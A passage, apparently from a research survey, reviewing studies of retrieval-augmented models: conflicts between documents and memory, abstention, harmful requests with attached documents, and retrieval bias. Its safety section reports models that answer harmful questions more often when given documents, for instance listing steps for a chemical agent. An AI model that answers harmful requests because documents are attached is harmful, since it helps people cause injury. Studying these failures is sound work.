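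GPT-4o followed the error in the altered passage 58% of the time, but only 38% of the time when four related passages were added. But with correct documents, the same change lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.1% to 92.2%, and Claude Opus's from 93.9% to 84.3%. The number of passages is one of the few settings in these experiments that any deployer can change, and the best number evidently depends on the model.

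### One question with four contexts

Pham and Tran built their benchmark GRACE to separate what a model knows from what it reads. Its contexts are sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a "capital" link from one entity to another. Every question comes with four versions of its context:

- the right facts;
- the same facts with one link on the path to the answer missing;
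- the same facts with the links on that path replaced by copies that lead to a wrong answer;
- the right links with the wrong copies next to them, so that they compete.

The question, the true answer and the answer the model gives without documents are the same in all four versions, so any difference in score must come from the context. The score is again the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

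Pham and Tran ran thirteen methods on this benchmark, some of them on only one of their two models. Some methods tell the model to follow the context, some alter how it picks its words or train it to balance the sources, some leave the choice to the model, and some start from memory. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, the methods that tell the model to follow the context or leave the choice to it scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that start from memory stayed near zero on wrong contexts but scored only 40 and 1 on right ones. No method did well on both right and wrong contexts, as the proofs about fixed rules predict.

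Some of those wrong answers were unavoidable, because Qwen without documents is wrong (44.6%) about as often as it is right (43.4%). The questions that Qwen answers correctly on its own are more revealing. When Pham and Tran gave it a wrong context for these questions and a prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge, it was right only 8.2% of the time.

Llama-3.1-8B, the second model, was right on 12.0% of such cases and wrong on 19.9%, and it abstained on most of the rest. This is a more acceptable way to fail, because a shop would much rather have an assistant send a customer to a human than confirm an expired deadline. A count of right answers alone doesn't show the difference.

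Pham and Tran propose a remedy that does not change the language model's weights. Before answering, the model writes short notes of relevant facts from memory. Each note is tied to a fact in the context, which it may confirm, contradict or extend. The model does this six times, and software counts how many runs produce each note. A small trained network converts the count and other signals into a confidence score. The language model then receives the question, the unedited context and the notes, with a verbal hedge on each note, and must state separately what comes from the context and what comes from its memory. A second small component, the selector, picks one of the candidate answers or abstains.

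On questions where the model knew the answer but read a wrong context, this raised the share of right answers from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. This is good evidence that system architecture can help. A single call with the document in view usually gave a wrong answer, while a different arrangement of calls to the same model recovered most of the right answers for Qwen, though not for Llama.

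It is less clear how much the notes contributed. Pham and Tran also report the Llama figure of 32.2% for their complete system, which includes trained components. Still, removing the notes lowered the overall score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama, more than removing any other part. In a mix where one context in four was right, the complete system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, against 29.4 and 27.5 for the best competing method. Its selector was set for exactly that share of right contexts, which gave it an advantage.

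There are bigger reasons for caution. The paper is a preprint, and its contexts are tidy sets of database facts, while a shop has pages of prose. Pham and Tran developed the system on GRACE and call their GRACE scores an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere. They then froze the system, wrote down their predictions and tested it on the *ClashEval* material, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With Llama it scored −29.1, which was 11.1 points above a plain reader but still means far more wrong answers than right ones. A method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of the questions scored −9.5. The selector had learned to estimate confidence from database facts and was badly overconfident on prose, assigning an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

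The gain also disappears when the model remembers nothing useful. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the model alone was wrong 60% of the time, the system with Qwen scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4. This limit matters for the shop, whose return period is private and can change. Few models will have learned it reliably, so eliciting the model's memory would mostly produce the outdated 30 days. The method suits public facts, such as the dose of a common drug, for which the model may well be a better source than a random web page.

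### Amplifying the document

Another group of methods changes how the model picks each token. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without it, and combines the two scores for each possible token:

final score = (1 + α) · score with the document − α · score without it

The number α sets how much the method amplifies the document's influence. The formula raises the odds with the document to the power 1 + α and divides the result by the odds without the document, raised to the power α.

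Suppose the shop's model alone gives 30 days a probability of 90% and 14 days 10%, and adding the current policy page raises 14 days to 60%. With α = 0.5, the odds for 14 days become 1.5^1.5 ÷ (1/9)^0.5, or about 5.5 to 1, so the method raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 85%. If instead the model has learned the new period and the page is out of date, the same arithmetic raises the probability of the wrong answer from 60% to 85%.

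AdaCAD sets α anew at each step, equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so that it pushes harder when the document and memory disagree more. Pham and Tran checked with Llama whether this α has any connection with which source is right. On wrong contexts, its average was 0.375 when the model's own answer was correct and 0.367 when it wasn't, a difference well within the margin of error. The consequences show in the cases where the model knew the answer and the context was wrong:

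| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 12.0% | 19.9% |
| CAD | 11–13% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 11–13% | 69.7% |
| Pham and Tran's system | 32.2% | 16.5% |

AdaCAD recovered none of the model's knowledge and mainly turned abstentions into errors. With correct contexts, though, it scored 66.8, the highest of any method, compared with 55.7 for the plain reader.

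The results in *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) make these methods look much better. On passages with a swapped answer, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 70.2% of the time with plain retrieval, 81.6% with CAD, 84.2% with AdaCAD and 88.2% with FIDES, the paper's own method. These percentages measure fidelity to the altered passage, so they count as successes outputs that GRACE would penalize. The two papers' findings about what the methods do are consistent, but their views differ on whether a deployer should want that behavior, which depends on how good the deployer's documents are. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong evidence.

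FIDES refines the technique by amplifying the document's influence mainly at tokens where the document and the model's memory strongly conflict. In a sentence such as "You have 14 days to return the shoes", they conflict only over the number, and amplifying the document equally at every word can damage the rest of the sentence. FIDES estimates the conflict at each token from the final probabilities and the model's internal states, but it does not determine whether the document is true. Like AdaCAD, it needs the model's token probabilities, and it also needs the internal states, so a shop that receives only text from the model cannot use it.

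### What an instruction changes

Almost every deployer can write an instruction, and instructions affect how closely a model follows the documents it is given. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told a GPT-4 model not to rely on previous knowledge, with a loose one, which asked it to use reasonable judgment. Under the loose prompt, the model followed the documents less, and its own confidence had more effect on the result. The strict prompt suits a shop whose pages are current, but if the pages are out of date, it also makes the model more likely to repeat their mistakes.

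Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, studied this choice more systematically. They told models to use only the documents, to prefer the documents and fall back on memory, or to prefer memory and fall back on the documents. They combined each instruction with documents that agreed with memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant to the question. They counted an answer as correct if it came from the source the instruction required, whether or not it was true. Restricting a model to its documents improved its score by up to 23 percentage points when the documents differed from its memory, but lowered it by up to 17 points when the retriever had delivered ideal documents.

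The family of the model mattered more than the researchers' instructions. When the documents conflicted with what the models remembered, switching the instruction to "only the documents" raised the scores of Qwen2.5 models by nearly 20 points and lowered those of Llama 3.1 models by up to 10.2. So a prompt that one team has tested carefully can have the opposite effect on another team's model. No model reached 50% on the strictest measure, which required a right answer to the same question under every instruction and with every kind of document. That is a severe test, since one wrong answer in nine fails the question. The models date from 2024, and larger ones did much better than smaller ones from the same family, which suggests that newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

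A more elaborate instruction can ask the model to check the document against what it knows. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested this on closed models using only prompts. Their procedure, Context-Driven Decomposition, has the model write out the answer the documents imply and the answer from its own knowledge, compare the two, identify the premise that causes any conflict and then decide. On 2,250 questions with altered documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 63.0% of the time with ordinary retrieval. A plain instruction to override the context where it conflicts with established facts raised this to 73.5%, and the full procedure raised it to 78.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from one extra instruction, which a deployer can add with almost no effort.

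The full procedure's additional gain came from swapped names and logical contradictions. When the alteration changed the timing of something, the procedure scored 71.3% and ordinary retrieval 68.8%, a difference too small to show which was better. An expired policy page poses the same kind of problem, and general knowledge of history or science won't help a model detect it.

Gemini had also generated the altered documents for its own test. On three Claude models, ordinary retrieval already scored 76% to 79%, and the procedure added 2 to 5 points, a gain that Chen and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. Gemini scored 44.7% without any documents, less than it did with the altered ones, so the altered documents must still have contained a good deal of useful material. In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues inserted common misconceptions into the context, and accuracy with ordinary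 retrieval fell to 15.0%.

They also checked whether the written steps influence the final answer, by inserting mistakes into them or cutting them short. Gemini's answers depended heavily on the steps, but the Claude models' answers did not. A deployer therefore shouldn't assume that a model's explanation for rejecting a document describes how the model reached its answer.

### Familiar facts and unstable habits

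If a model resists documents when it is confident, it should resist them most when they contradict facts that its training text repeated often. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this by repeating a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. One of the short prompts states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé and colleagues ran 47,299 such prompts on 31 models from four families, and added questions about athletes, authors, companies and languages.

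Larger models kept to memory more, as Longpre and colleagues had found with T5, partly because they have more stored in memory. The smaller models in two of the families could not name the author of a single book in the test even without a conflict, so we can't learn how they weigh evidence from the fact that they accept a false author. As expected, 17 of the 31 models kept to memory more for countries that people write about often. Familiarity had no such effect in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. Models trained on enormous amounts of text may store even rare facts firmly, or the researchers' proxy for familiarity, how often a word occurs in general English text, may be a poor match for Qwen's training data.

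Post-training also changed how often models answered from memory, but not in a consistent direction. It lowered the rate for Qwen3 models by 10 percentage points on the capitals. Compared with their base models, the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 answered from memory 41 points more often, and the versions trained for reasoning 14 points less often. Providers made these training choices, perhaps without considering retrieval, and deployers get the result with the weights.

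The behaviour behind these averages is unstable. The wording of the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 points (the paper's abstract gives 80). All 31 models were more likely to accept the false statement when it was expanded into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. On the older Pythia models, even an unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, could have a similar effect. One of them went from accepting the false capital 29% of the time to 93%. The same paragraph made several newer models much more likely to answer from memory.

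Most of these models are small by current standards, and a sentence claiming that London is in Poland is very different from a returns policy. Larger, more heavily trained models may well be more consistent. But Fouilhé and colleagues make a strong case that how closely a model follows its documents is not a fixed trait a deployer could look up. The shop would have to test its own model with its own template and pages, and with the different ways customers phrase their questions.

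### Inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that influence whether it follows the document or its memory. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, each computing its own weights over the earlier tokens. Some heads copy tokens from the context. When the model is about to produce the number of days, such a head can put most of its weight on "14" in the policy page and raise that token's score. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers process each token's vector separately and play a large part in recalling stored facts. Given a question about returns, they can raise the score of "30".

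In a simplified picture, these contributions add up. If copying adds 3 to the score of "14" and recall adds 2 to the score of "30", the difference is 1, which gives odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, in favor of the document's answer. A clearer passage would strengthen copying, and a more familiar fact would strengthen recall. Pham and Tran cite Ortu and others (2024), who describe this sort of competition between recall and copying.

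Fouilhé and colleagues tracked the competition across layers with the logit lens, which converts the vector after each layer to token probabilities as though it were the model's final output. With 500 prompts per condition, the gap between the false capital and the remembered one opened decisively only in the second half of the network, in every family. They connect this with experiments by Meng and others (2022), in which middle feed-forward layers processed the subject of a fact and later layers formed the prediction. However, the logit lens shows only when a preference becomes readable as a word, and earlier layers might already hold it in a form that the technique can't read.

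According to Pham and Tran, Zhao and others (2025) found both answers represented inside a model even when its output gave only one. This fits well with the jump from 8.2% to 67.0% on GRACE. Reading a wrong document evidently doesn't erase the model's remembered answer, and a second call with a different prompt can bring it out. It also means the remembered 30 days is still inside the shop's model when the assistant correctly answers 14, and another wording could make the assistant answer 30 instead.

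Fouilhé and colleagues, summarising Li and others (2025), report that memory is not confined to a few attention heads that someone could switch off. A head that promotes the document in one prompt can promote memory in another after a slight change in the degree of conflict between them, and the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up. An intervention tuned on one kind of conflict may therefore fail on another. Such an intervention also requires access to the model's weights.

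### Training the choice into the weights

If training sets the balance between document and memory, more training should be able to improve it, as Longpre and colleagues showed in 2021. Their method taught the model to always trust the passage. Teaching it to use correct passages and resist wrong ones is harder. Huang, Sun and colleagues attempt this in *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) with a method called TRACE.

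TRACE creates its training examples from debates between models. The model to be trained answers a question using a retrieved passage, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a third model ends the debate after at most five rounds. The debate produces right answers, plausible wrong ones and points where the model switches between them. Huang and colleagues label each example by whether the model's memory, the passage or both support the correct answer. They then train the model to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The debate takes place only during training, so the finished model answers in a single call.

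The tests used questions with right and wrong passages and required an exact match with the reference answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on three kinds of question.

| Questions | Right passage: before | Right passage: after | Wrong passage: before | Wrong passage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 74.35% | 86.91% | 11.31% | 37.48% |
| Several steps, one wrong | 65.68% | 90.92% | 13.47% | 47.64% |
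| Several steps, several wrong | 66.39% | 91.05% | 8.06% | 39.04% |

Training improved answers with both right and wrong documents, whereas the decoding methods improved answers with right documents by worsening them with wrong ones. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The trained Qwen model still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly when given wrong passages.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with choosing between sources. The untrained Qwen model, asked without any passage, was right on only 26% to 32% of the questions in the wrong-passage tests, so the trained model scored higher with a misleading passage than the original had with none. The trained model may have learned the style of the benchmark's questions and answers. Experiments that removed parts of the method also suggest this. The average score fell from 65.5% to 62.8% without the debates,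 and to 61.4% without a separate measure that stops the model from breaking off too early, for instance after "First" when the answer is "First Lady of the United States". Knowledgeable-R1, an earlier reinforcement learning method, had already reached 29% to 44% on the wrong passages with the same model. It also did better than TRACE on some questions that mix useful and useless passages, which is mostly what a real retriever delivers. Huang and colleagues left out questions that neither source could answer, so TRACE doesn't teach the model when to abstain.

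*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TCR, a method that requires much less training and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. TCR uses two encoders to estimate whether the passage is relevant and whether it is factually consistent, and separately estimates whether the model could answer unaided. It gives the model these estimates as trained vectors placed before the input. Ye, Chen and colleagues report that TCR cut the rate at which misleading passages overrode correct knowledge by 29.3 percentage points compared with a prompt. On GRACE, though, Pham and Tran report that TCR with Llama scored 17.0, while the plain reader scored 27.5. Neither result is independent, since the first comes from TCR's developers and the second from researchers promoting a competing system. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the trained signals work on conflicts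 like those they were trained on and transfer poorly to others, which was also the weakness of Pham and Tran's own selector.

A deployer needs the model's weights to run TRACE, and at least the ability to insert vectors into the model to run TCR. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had neither, because they used closed models. A team with an open-weight model could train it this way, but would have to repeat the training and testing whenever it switched models.

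## Experiments on guessing, refusing and taking sides

In most of the conflict experiments, the document contained an answer, right or wrong, but real retrievers often return pages that don't answer the question. Suppose a customer wants to return shoes that she bought with a gift card, and the retriever finds the general returns page and a page about ordering gift cards. Neither covers her case, so the assistant has to guess or admit that it can't tell. Post-training has also taught the model to refuse most harmful requests, and may have led it to favour one side on questions with no single right answer. Adding documents can change whether the model guesses, refuses or takes sides, and not always in the direction a deployer would expect.

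### When the documents lack the answer

To measure guessing, researchers first have to establish which questions the documents can answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an expired policy page that lists a 30-day return period is sufficient for a question about how long customers have to return an item. If the retriever returns both the expired page and the current one, and nothing shows which is in force, the context is insufficient because it contradicts itself. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about his train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

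The definition needs no reference answer, so a deployer can apply it to live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. Joren and colleagues used it to sort questions from three benchmarks: FreshQA, about facts that change over time; Musique, which requires combining two to four facts; and HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. The documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions, even though that benchmark supplies its own documents.

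The larger models often answered correctly even with insufficient documents. GPT-4o was right on 44% to 61% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33% to 40%. Sometimes a model remembered the answer or filled in one missing link from memory, and sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. A system that abstained whenever its documents fell short would therefore lose many right answers about public facts. It would lose far fewer about the shop's gift-card rules, which the model is unlikely to have learned.

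The 115 hand-labelled cases give the clearest picture of guessing, because people rather than a model decided which contexts were sufficient.

| Model | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
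| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Only about 52 cases had insufficient context, so each one counts for nearly two percentage points, but the differences between models are still large. Pham and Tran's scale subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that always abstained would score 0. On these cases, GPT-4o scored about +8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about −31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model when the documents had the answer, but one of the worst guessers when they didn't. A shop that tested its assistant only on questions its pages can answer would not see this guessing.

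### Whether documents make guessing worse

Joren and colleagues also claim that retrieval makes models less able to abstain when they should. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% when documents were added, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any material in the context may raise a model's confidence.

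However, these percentages cover all the questions, including those that the documents answered, and retrieval is meant to help a model answer those. Gemini's 100% comes from the time-sensitive questions, for which 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient. A perfect system that relied only on the documents would have abstained on the other 22.6%, not far from Gemini's 18.6%, assuming both of Gemini's figures cover the same questions. A proper test would compare abstentions with and without documents on only the questions that the documents can't answer, but Joren and colleagues don't report one.

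Their results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. On Musique, retrieval cut abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and wrong ones fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, abstentions rose slightly. So there is good evidence that models often guess when their documents lack the answer, but much weaker evidence that the documents cause the guessing. Training that grades answers only as right or wrong already rewards guessing.

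### Training a model to abstain, or deciding for it

An obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of abstention. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with documents, and in one version they replaced the answer with "I don't know" for 400 questions whose context was insufficient. On Musique, the trained model abstained less than the original and gave more wrong answers:

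| Mistral 7B with retrieval | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| Trained with 400 "I don't know" examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Training on answers alone removed abstention entirely, and the 400 examples restored only a little of it. The training was light and unstable, and the model was small. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever saved version of the model had the most right answers, which favours versions that guess. A provider with more data and a different reward could surely do better. For a deployer, the experiment is a warning that training a model on the company's own questions and answers can make it abstain less, even if the company wanted to keep that behaviour.

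The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and use a separate step to decide whether to release its answer. Joren and colleagues had the model estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and had a second model judge whether the context was sufficient. Logistic regression combined the two signals into one score, and the system abstained when the score fell below a threshold. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, this raised the share of right answers among those released by up to 2–10%. The benefit varied, and for Gemma on Musique the sufficiency signal had zero weight in the fitted regression.

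This method works with closed models, because the shop can request the two most likely answers and their probabilities in a prompt. The shop could set a high threshold for questions about deadlines and a low one for questions about shoe care. But it would need a set of questions with known answers to fit the formula.

### Harmful requests with documents attached

Whether a model should abstain depends on the evidence, but it should refuse some requests whatever its documents contain. Retrieval might help with this, since a model that must answer from encyclopedia articles has less opportunity to produce something dangerous. An and colleagues tested this with eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, from malware to political campaigning. They supplied five Wikipedia paragraphs with each question and used the model Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

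Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs than without them. An and colleagues also grouped the cases by whether any of the five paragraphs contained harmful material relevant to the question.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
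| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe passages were the more dangerous kind, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained one. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers with retrieval was therefore

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

and about four-fifths of its unsafe answers followed harmless passages. Without passages, the model had given unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories, and with them it did so in all 16. A deployer who checks every document for dangerous content would have prevented only the smaller part of this increase.

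An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless information in a harmful way. Given an article about police who track vehicles by GPS, one model produced advice on using GPS to escape pursuit. Something similar could happen in the shop if a customer asked how to return worn shoes as new and the retriever found an internal page on how staff inspect returns. In other cases, the model added harmful material from its own memory, even though the instruction limited it to the documents. Explicitly allowing it to use its own knowledge barely changed the rate of unsafe answers.

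Llama 3 8B's use of memory is surprising because it followed the same restriction very closely on harmless questions. When An and colleagues gave it five random paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% of those questions correctly, so it was hardly using memory. They suspect that safety training consists mostly of bare requests, that the model treats an instruction to summarise sources as a different and innocent task, and that once it starts to answer, it answers as helpfully as it can. This fits the finding that even one passage could change a model's behaviour, and that more passages tended to change it further. But the explanation is a conjecture, and the study did not examine the models' internal states to test it.

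### Failing to find the answer can look like safety

Gemma 7B appeared to be an exception, because it gave slightly fewer unsafe answers when it had safe passages. An and colleagues then gave all the models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often responding that the passages had no relevant information. The other ten models answered 64% to 78% correctly and declined fewer than 5%. So Gemma's apparent safety with retrieval came at least partly from poor reading comprehension, and a version that understood the passages better might have given unsafe answers more often.

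Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) designed *RAG-Safety-Bench* to separate these explanations. They gave each model 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They chose the documents in advance so that a poor retriever couldn't make a model look safe by failing to find the harmful answer.

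The experiments used five small open-weight models, and two measures of their answers matter here. The first is whether an answer was harmful, as judged by a majority of three judge models. The second, shown in the table below, is accuracy, or how often a model gave the specific answer the question asked for. An answer can be accurate without being harmful, for instance when it only describes a historical event.

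| Model | No documents | Contain the answer | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The rates of harmful answers were lower but followed much the same pattern. In all five models, they were highest when the documents contained the answer and lowest when the documents were random. With documents on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they had been without documents, or safer. Phi-4 became slightly less safe, though it still gave few harmful answers, and Qwen2.5 became clearly less safe. Without documents, Qwen2.5 refused one question about a chemical agent. With documents on the topic, it noted that they didn't contain the answer but still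 gave a list of steps.

The low rates with random documents are only partly reassuring, because a model may refuse for lack of information rather than because a request is harmful. Asked about a method for causing fatal accidents, Phi-4 without documents refused because the request was harmful. With random documents, it replied that its texts were about gardening and didn't mention the subject. Both responses are safe, but the second doesn't show that the model would refuse if it retrieved a document containing the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted the two kinds of refusal separately, and refusals for lack of information generally became more common as the documents became less relevant. Testing an assistant on an index with no dangerous material therefore tells a deployer little about how it will behave once such material is added.

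Models that were better at reading harmless documents tended to give fewer accurate answers to harmful questions (correlation −0.70), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Phi-4 read harmless documents best and gave the fewest accurate answers to harmful questions when the documents contained those answers. With only five models, the correlation is weak evidence of a general rule, but the results show that a model can read well and still refuse.

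### Why the safety studies partly disagree

In both studies, documents with harmful content raised the risk a lot. Harmless documents made most of An and colleagues' models less safe, but had a clear effect on only one of the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this. An and colleagues included requests to compose something, such as a speech promoting climate change denial. A model can draw plenty of material for such a speech from an accurate article about deniers' arguments and how to counter them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked mainly for specific facts, which a document either contains or doesn't. They also left out specialised advice, such as legal or medical advice, because whether it is harmful depends so much on the situation.

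The two studies also defined "safe" documents differently. An and colleagues treated a passage as unsafe only if two judge models both labelled it unsafe. Some passages that helped with a harmful answer may therefore have ended up in the safe group, although a manual check of a sample suggested that the method worked well. Indira Saravanan and Fraser instead removed the document known to contain the answer. The studies also used different models, or at least different versions, with different safety training.

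Disagreement about what counts as harmful adds further noise. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* agreed only moderately to substantially, with scores of 0.47 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge flagged 0.8% of the answers about financial crimes and another flagged 23%, so a bank relying on the first would conclude that it had almost no problem. The overall trends were still similar whichever judge was used.

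The studies agree more about which models are safest. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval is likely to be the safest with it, and this held for Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 in the newer benchmark. But Qwen2.5 ranked third without documents and last when the documents contained the answer or covered the topic. A provider's published safety scores are therefore reasonable for shortlisting models, but not for making the final choice.

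Researchers have reported a similar decline in search agents, which are models that decide what to look up. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite Yu, Stroebl and others (2025), who concluded that the decline is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. In ordinary RAG, lengthening the context with random documents didn't make any of the five models less safe, which suggests that the content of the documents does matter there. Both findings could be right if searching itself changes an agent's behaviour, but an experiment that supplies the documents in advance can't test that.

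Neither study of harmful requests tested a leading model of 2026. The strongest models in An and colleagues' experiment were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show that a large decline isn't inevitable, but neither study shows whether newer models are as robust. Both studies also tested models without a deployer's own filters, so they don't show how much those filters would add.

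### Where a slant comes from

Some questions have many correct answers. If someone asks for a famous athlete, Simone Biles and Usain Bolt are both correct, but a system that nearly always names men has a slant that checking answers one at a time would not reveal. If the system uses retrieval, the slant could come from the document collection, the retriever that selects from it, or the model.

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured all of these on one scale. For questions about public figures, a document or answer about a woman counts as +1 and one about a man as −1. For political questions with a liberal and a conservative option, conservative counts as +1 and liberal as −1. The bias is the average over all questions, so if every answer names one person, a score of −0.52 means that 76% of the people named are men. The retriever, which supplied one document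 per question, scored −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics.

| Model | Gender, model alone | Gender, with retrieval | Politics, model alone | Politics, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Retrieval made the Llama and Mistral models' political answers much more balanced, although the documents leaned liberal. It did not have this effect on answers about gender. Gemma received the same political documents as the others and stayed almost exactly neutral, so the remaining differences between the models must come from their weights.

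Kim and colleagues describe the relationship with a linear formula:

R = s · E + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system, E the bias of the retrieved documents and L the bias of the model alone. The sensitivity s measures how much a change in the documents affects the answers, and ε covers other influences, such as how relevant the documents are. To test the formula, the researchers trained versions of the retriever with biases across the whole range and connected them to six models. For all six, the system's bias rose roughly linearly with the retriever's.

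In the formula, setting E = 0 still leaves the model's own slant L, so a neutral retriever doesn't produce neutral answers. To balance Llama 3.1 8B's answers on gender, the retriever had to score +0.38, which means that about 69% of its documents were about women. A line through this point and the original result gives a sensitivity of about 1, and the same calculation for politics gives about 0.6. For Gemma 2 27B on politics, it gives only about 0.1, so the documents hardly moved its answers. These are rough estimates from two points each, but they show how much a retriever's effect depends on the model and the subject. In further tests, Kim and colleagues found a case in which sensitivity was so low and the model's slant so strong that no retriever could balance the answers.

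Deployers can use a retriever to control the slant of answers from a model they can't change. The retriever had only 109 million weights, yet it could offset the slant of a model with 405 billion, with little loss in the quality of its search results. Changing the mix of documents in the collection also shifted the answers steadily, unless the retriever was already heavily biased. But a retriever that corrects one model's slant may push another model's answers too far or not far enough.

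### Several documents, and answers that don't count

Kim and colleagues retrieved a single document for each question, but most systems supply several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the formula to cover this by replacing s · E with

w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k

where E₁ is the slant of the document in first position and w₁ is the weight of that position. They estimated the weights by varying which group the document in each position favoured and recording the answers. With four open models, the fitted formula predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings.

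The weights differed between models, and each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. Some positions had negative weights, so placing a document that favoured one side there shifted the answers towards the other side. A shop that places one balancing document at the end of the list therefore can't assume it helps. Zhao and colleagues used the fitted weights to choose documents that were both relevant and likely to produce balanced answers, which reduced the bias in most settings. Like the retriever correction, this method doesn't change the model.

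They point out a weakness in their measure that resembles Gemma 7B's false safety. A refusal favours neither group and counts as 0, so a system that refuses every question has no measured bias. They therefore recommend reporting how many questions a system answered along with its bias. They also stress that equal shares are a sensible target only because they built the questions to have two equally good answers. Equal shares would be the wrong target for a question with one correct answer, such as who wrote *Hamlet*.

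### Documents that argue for something

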